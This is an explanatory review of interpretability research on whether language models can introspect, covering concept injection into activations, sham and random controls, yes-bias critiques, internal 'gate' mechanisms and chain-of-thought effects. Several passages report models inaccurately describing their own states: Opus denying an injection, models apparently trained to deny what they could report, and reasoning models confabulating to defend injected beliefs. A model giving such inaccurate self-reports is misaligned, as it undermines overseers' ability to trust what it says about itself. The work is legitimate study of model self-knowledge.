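A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text, including the hidden states that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey looked for the activations that go with particular words. For "bread", Lindsey recorded a hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words:

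v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

*Concept injection* adds this list of numbers to the hidden states while the model processes an unrelated text:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. If α is large enough, the model starts to produce text about bread, which is some evidence that v represents the concept of bread.

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey injected one of 50 concepts, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply. On control trials, Lindsey injected nothing. To succeed, a model had to reply coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept.

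Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

The order matters because a model can discover an injection by reading its own reply. With "amphitheaters" injected into a late layer, Opus first denied noticing anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", called this odd, and changed its answer to yes. Anyone reading the reply could have noticed the same odd phrase. A model that begins its reply with "yes" has not yet written anything that could reveal the injection.

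The model might still say yes for another reason, for example because a yes lets it go on to talk about amphitheaters. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

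A LessWrong post, *Introspection or Entropy? Re-examining Concept Injection*, questions this control after testing 14 open-weight models. How much an injection changes the answers depends on how confident the model was beforehand. If an injection adds 3 to the log-odds of yes on every question, it raises a 1% probability of yes to 17%, but it raises a 0.01% probability only to 0.2%, and an experimenter counting answers would probably see no change. A model with a 1% starting probability of yes could still give no false alarms in 100 trials. Naming the right concept doesn't prove that the model noticed the injection either, because once the model has said yes, the injection itself makes the concept's name more likely.

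The post recommends comparing log-odds instead of counting answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, using control questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. A general shift toward answering yes explained the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also attributes yes-or-no detection to such a shift. These results undermine the test in small models, but they don't show that Opus had the same bias.

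### Eight models at chance

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, took over 78,000 measurements on eight downloadable models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's activations, for example by setting them to zero or replacing them, and asked whether its computation had changed. Three comparisons served as controls:

- In *sham runs*, nothing changed. A model that always says yes does no better than chance when its answers are compared with these.
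- In *random-change runs*, Ferrara disturbed the activations in a random direction, to check whether a model was noticing only general disruption.
- An outside reader, which was an unaltered copy of the model, saw only the visible text. This shows how much one could guess without access to the altered activations.

The table gives the share of usable reports that claimed a change, for two models with about seven billion parameters.

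| Model | Targeted change | Sham | Random change | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9% | 89.5% | 100% | 82.6% |

Without the sham runs, Mistral would seem to detect 95% of the changes. In a larger set of 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the reports separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara calculates that any advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points. That precise figure comes entirely from these two models. The other six contributed 10 to 88 pairs each, which in most cases is enough to rule out reliable detection but not a weak ability to detect changes.

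The activations contained information about the changes that the models did not report. A simple classifier reading the activations could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers it made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report the changes. When tested with random replacements it had not seen in training, the copy was right on all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs, so the test can register correct reports.

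Training may have created this ability rather than revealed it. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) raises the same question. A 7B DeepSeek model detected and named injected concepts in 0.4% of trials before training, and afterwards reached 85% accuracy on concepts not used in training.

Phi-4 claimed a change in 58.0% of runs with a random disturbance but in only 29.5% of runs with the targeted change, which was close to its rate in sham runs. Some internal changes therefore affected its answers, though perhaps only by making it more likely to say yes. Qwen always denied that anything had changed, but its average confidence in that denial was 62% after a real change and 86% after a sham. Information about the change may have affected its confidence but not its answer, or the disruption could have made it less confident about everything. Asking for its confidence on an unrelated question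 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Ferrara's result conflicts less with Lindsey's than it appears to, because Ferrara's models were much smaller than Opus and the changes made to them did not correspond to known concepts. When Lindsey injected random directions into Opus, they had to be much stronger than concept directions to have any effect, and even then Opus noticed only 9 of 100.

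Ferrara also compared asking the model about the change before and after it answered the benchmark question. Beforehand, the model has no output to read, whereas afterwards a garbled answer could reveal the change, or the signal might have faded. Reports were at chance in both conditions, but the "after" condition hid the question and answer from the model and imposed no real delay, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing an answer helps or hurts detection.

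### A document about introspection

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a first message and a short reply that they had written for it. They stopped the injection before asking about it in a second message. Traces of the injection could remain because a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. The visible text was identical with and without the injection.

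The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer yes. In one condition, the first message included a document arguing that language models can introspect. The document explained how earlier internal states can affect later processing and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| | Yes, nothing injected | Yes, concept injected |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

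The document raised the log-odds of a false alarm by about 1.4, as it would if it made the model more willing to say yes. If that were its only effect, the log-odds in the second column would rise by about the same amount, taking the rate from 0.3% to only about 1.2%, far short of 39.9%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the gap is too large for a uniform shift to explain.

The injection might instead affect the model's answer to any question it is unsure about. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen and oxygen, moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the model was already nearly certain of them. Answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the answer to the question about injection did.

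Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model could identify the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. They read the model's choice from a late layer, before the final output. With the document, this choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, up from 0.61. One bit halves the number of candidates, and perfect identification requires 3.17 bits. In the best of their 24 prompts, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

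A general tendency to answer yes cannot explain why a model picks "programming" from a shuffled list. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a trace of the concept could bias that choice without the model recognizing that anyone had inserted it.

The document's content mattered in this model. The average of its accuracy on injected and uninjected trials was 70% with the document on introspection, but at most 57% with filler text of the same length or a cheerful text about gardening. With the introspection document, this average rose to 84% when the researchers wrongly told the model that they had retrained its weights, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made. When they asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the filler text worked best.

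Nor does the document help every model. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it.

In Qwen, the signal for yes was strongest around layer 60 of 64 and then dropped sharply. The document may therefore have helped an existing signal reach the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that training taught models to deny having inner states.

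### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest downloadable models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly detected which concept was injected, its wrong guesses would probably have resembled that concept.

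The model also claimed detection earlier than it named a concept, often with the first word of its reply. Wrong names came about 12 words in, and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. Continued injection probably helped by pushing the concept's word into the reply.

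Some of the detections were not real. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself more often, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found that at such layers, no false claim of this kind was as common as Qwen's reports of injections in itself. They conclude that a bias toward answering yes explains only part of the effect there.

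In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these reports inside Gemma 3 27B. They found patterns of activity, which they call gates, that normally make the model deny detecting an injection. Other patterns, earlier in the network, respond to injections in many different directions and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The reset had much less effect on naming. When the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and had the model complete it, the model named the concept 46.2% of the time with the reset and 57.7% without it. Noticing and naming therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms.

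They also compared versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. Early versions reported an injection whether or not there was one. The ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. This supports the idea that models learn to deny some of what they could report.

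A mechanism like this might respond to anything unusual, whatever the source. Singh and colleagues tested four open-weight models with a third kind of trial, in which they pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. The models often reported an injection even when the instructions explained the difference. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), vision-language models often made the related mistake of reporting an injected concept as something visible in the image.

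A response to anything unusual could meet the lightweight definition of introspection without meeting Singh and colleagues' stricter one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favorable. It found that, before answering, a model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. The paper interprets this as a functional form of metacognition.

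### Choices and reports with a shared cause

Injection is an artificial disturbance, and a model might notice it without knowing anything about its ordinary decisions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to the fictional characters whose preferences Plunkett and colleagues had taught to models through example choices. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 characters, but never on reports. Early in training, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the preference weights it reported barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83.

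They then taught the early and late versions the preferences of new characters, one at a time, by training small sets of additional weights. For each character, they estimated how much every component of the additional weights contributed to the choices, and how much it contributed to the reports. If a and b are these two lists of contributions, their similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

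which is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. Over 32 pairs of models, the average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones.

Atkinson and colleagues found stronger evidence of a shared cause by intervening on the models. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the effect on the other task returned. Recovering the same share took 8 to 12 times fewer components in accurate models than in inaccurate ones.

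The similarity scores overlap too much to certify an individual model. Across characters within one model, similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with the accuracy of the model's reports. A shared cause doesn't show that the model observes itself choosing, since a stored description could produce both the choice and the report. But it does make the report more than a plausible story that happens to be right, because the same learned information guides both.

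### What written reasoning could add or spoil

The introspection document shows that text in the prompt can help an internal signal affect the answer. A model in thinking mode might write similar text itself, or it might write that language models have no thoughts to detect and then answer no.

A model can also get the answer from text, as when Opus noticed the word "amphitheaters" in its own reply. Lederman and Mahowald tested a milder version of this by changing the model's earlier "Ok." to the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised the rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of detecting the injection by up to 11.4. The word never caused a false alarm when nothing was injected, so it seems to have mainly helped the model guess which concept it was. A long chain of thought written during an injection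 could contain many such clues.

No published study seems to have compared concept injection with thinking on and off. Lederman and Mahowald switched Qwen3's thinking off. Ferrara tried two models that reason before answering, but their chains of thought interfered with the required answer format, leaving 12 usable pairs from one model and none from the other. Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will notice a change. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that models defended an altered topic in their chains of thought instead of recognizing that it had been altered.

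Atkinson and colleagues provide the closest comparison, as they also tested their Qwen3-32B model with reasoning switched on. By the end of training, its reports were about as accurate with reasoning as without it. Earlier in training, reasoning prevented most of the drop in accuracy seen without it. This was a single run, and it doesn't show that reasoning gave the model better access to its preferences, because the model could have inferred the weights from imaginary choices it wrote out. If it also reasoned before choosing, its choices and reports could have agreed because both drew on the same common sense about what people like.

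A better experiment would inject a concept while the model reads the question, stop the injection before the model begins its chain of thought, and include trials with no injection. An outside reader would see each chain only up to the first mention of anything unusual. If the model's next sentence distinguished injected trials from the others when the reader could not, the signal must have come from inside the model. If the model's accuracy improved only after that point, and a reader given the rest of the chain did equally well, the signal more likely came from the written text.
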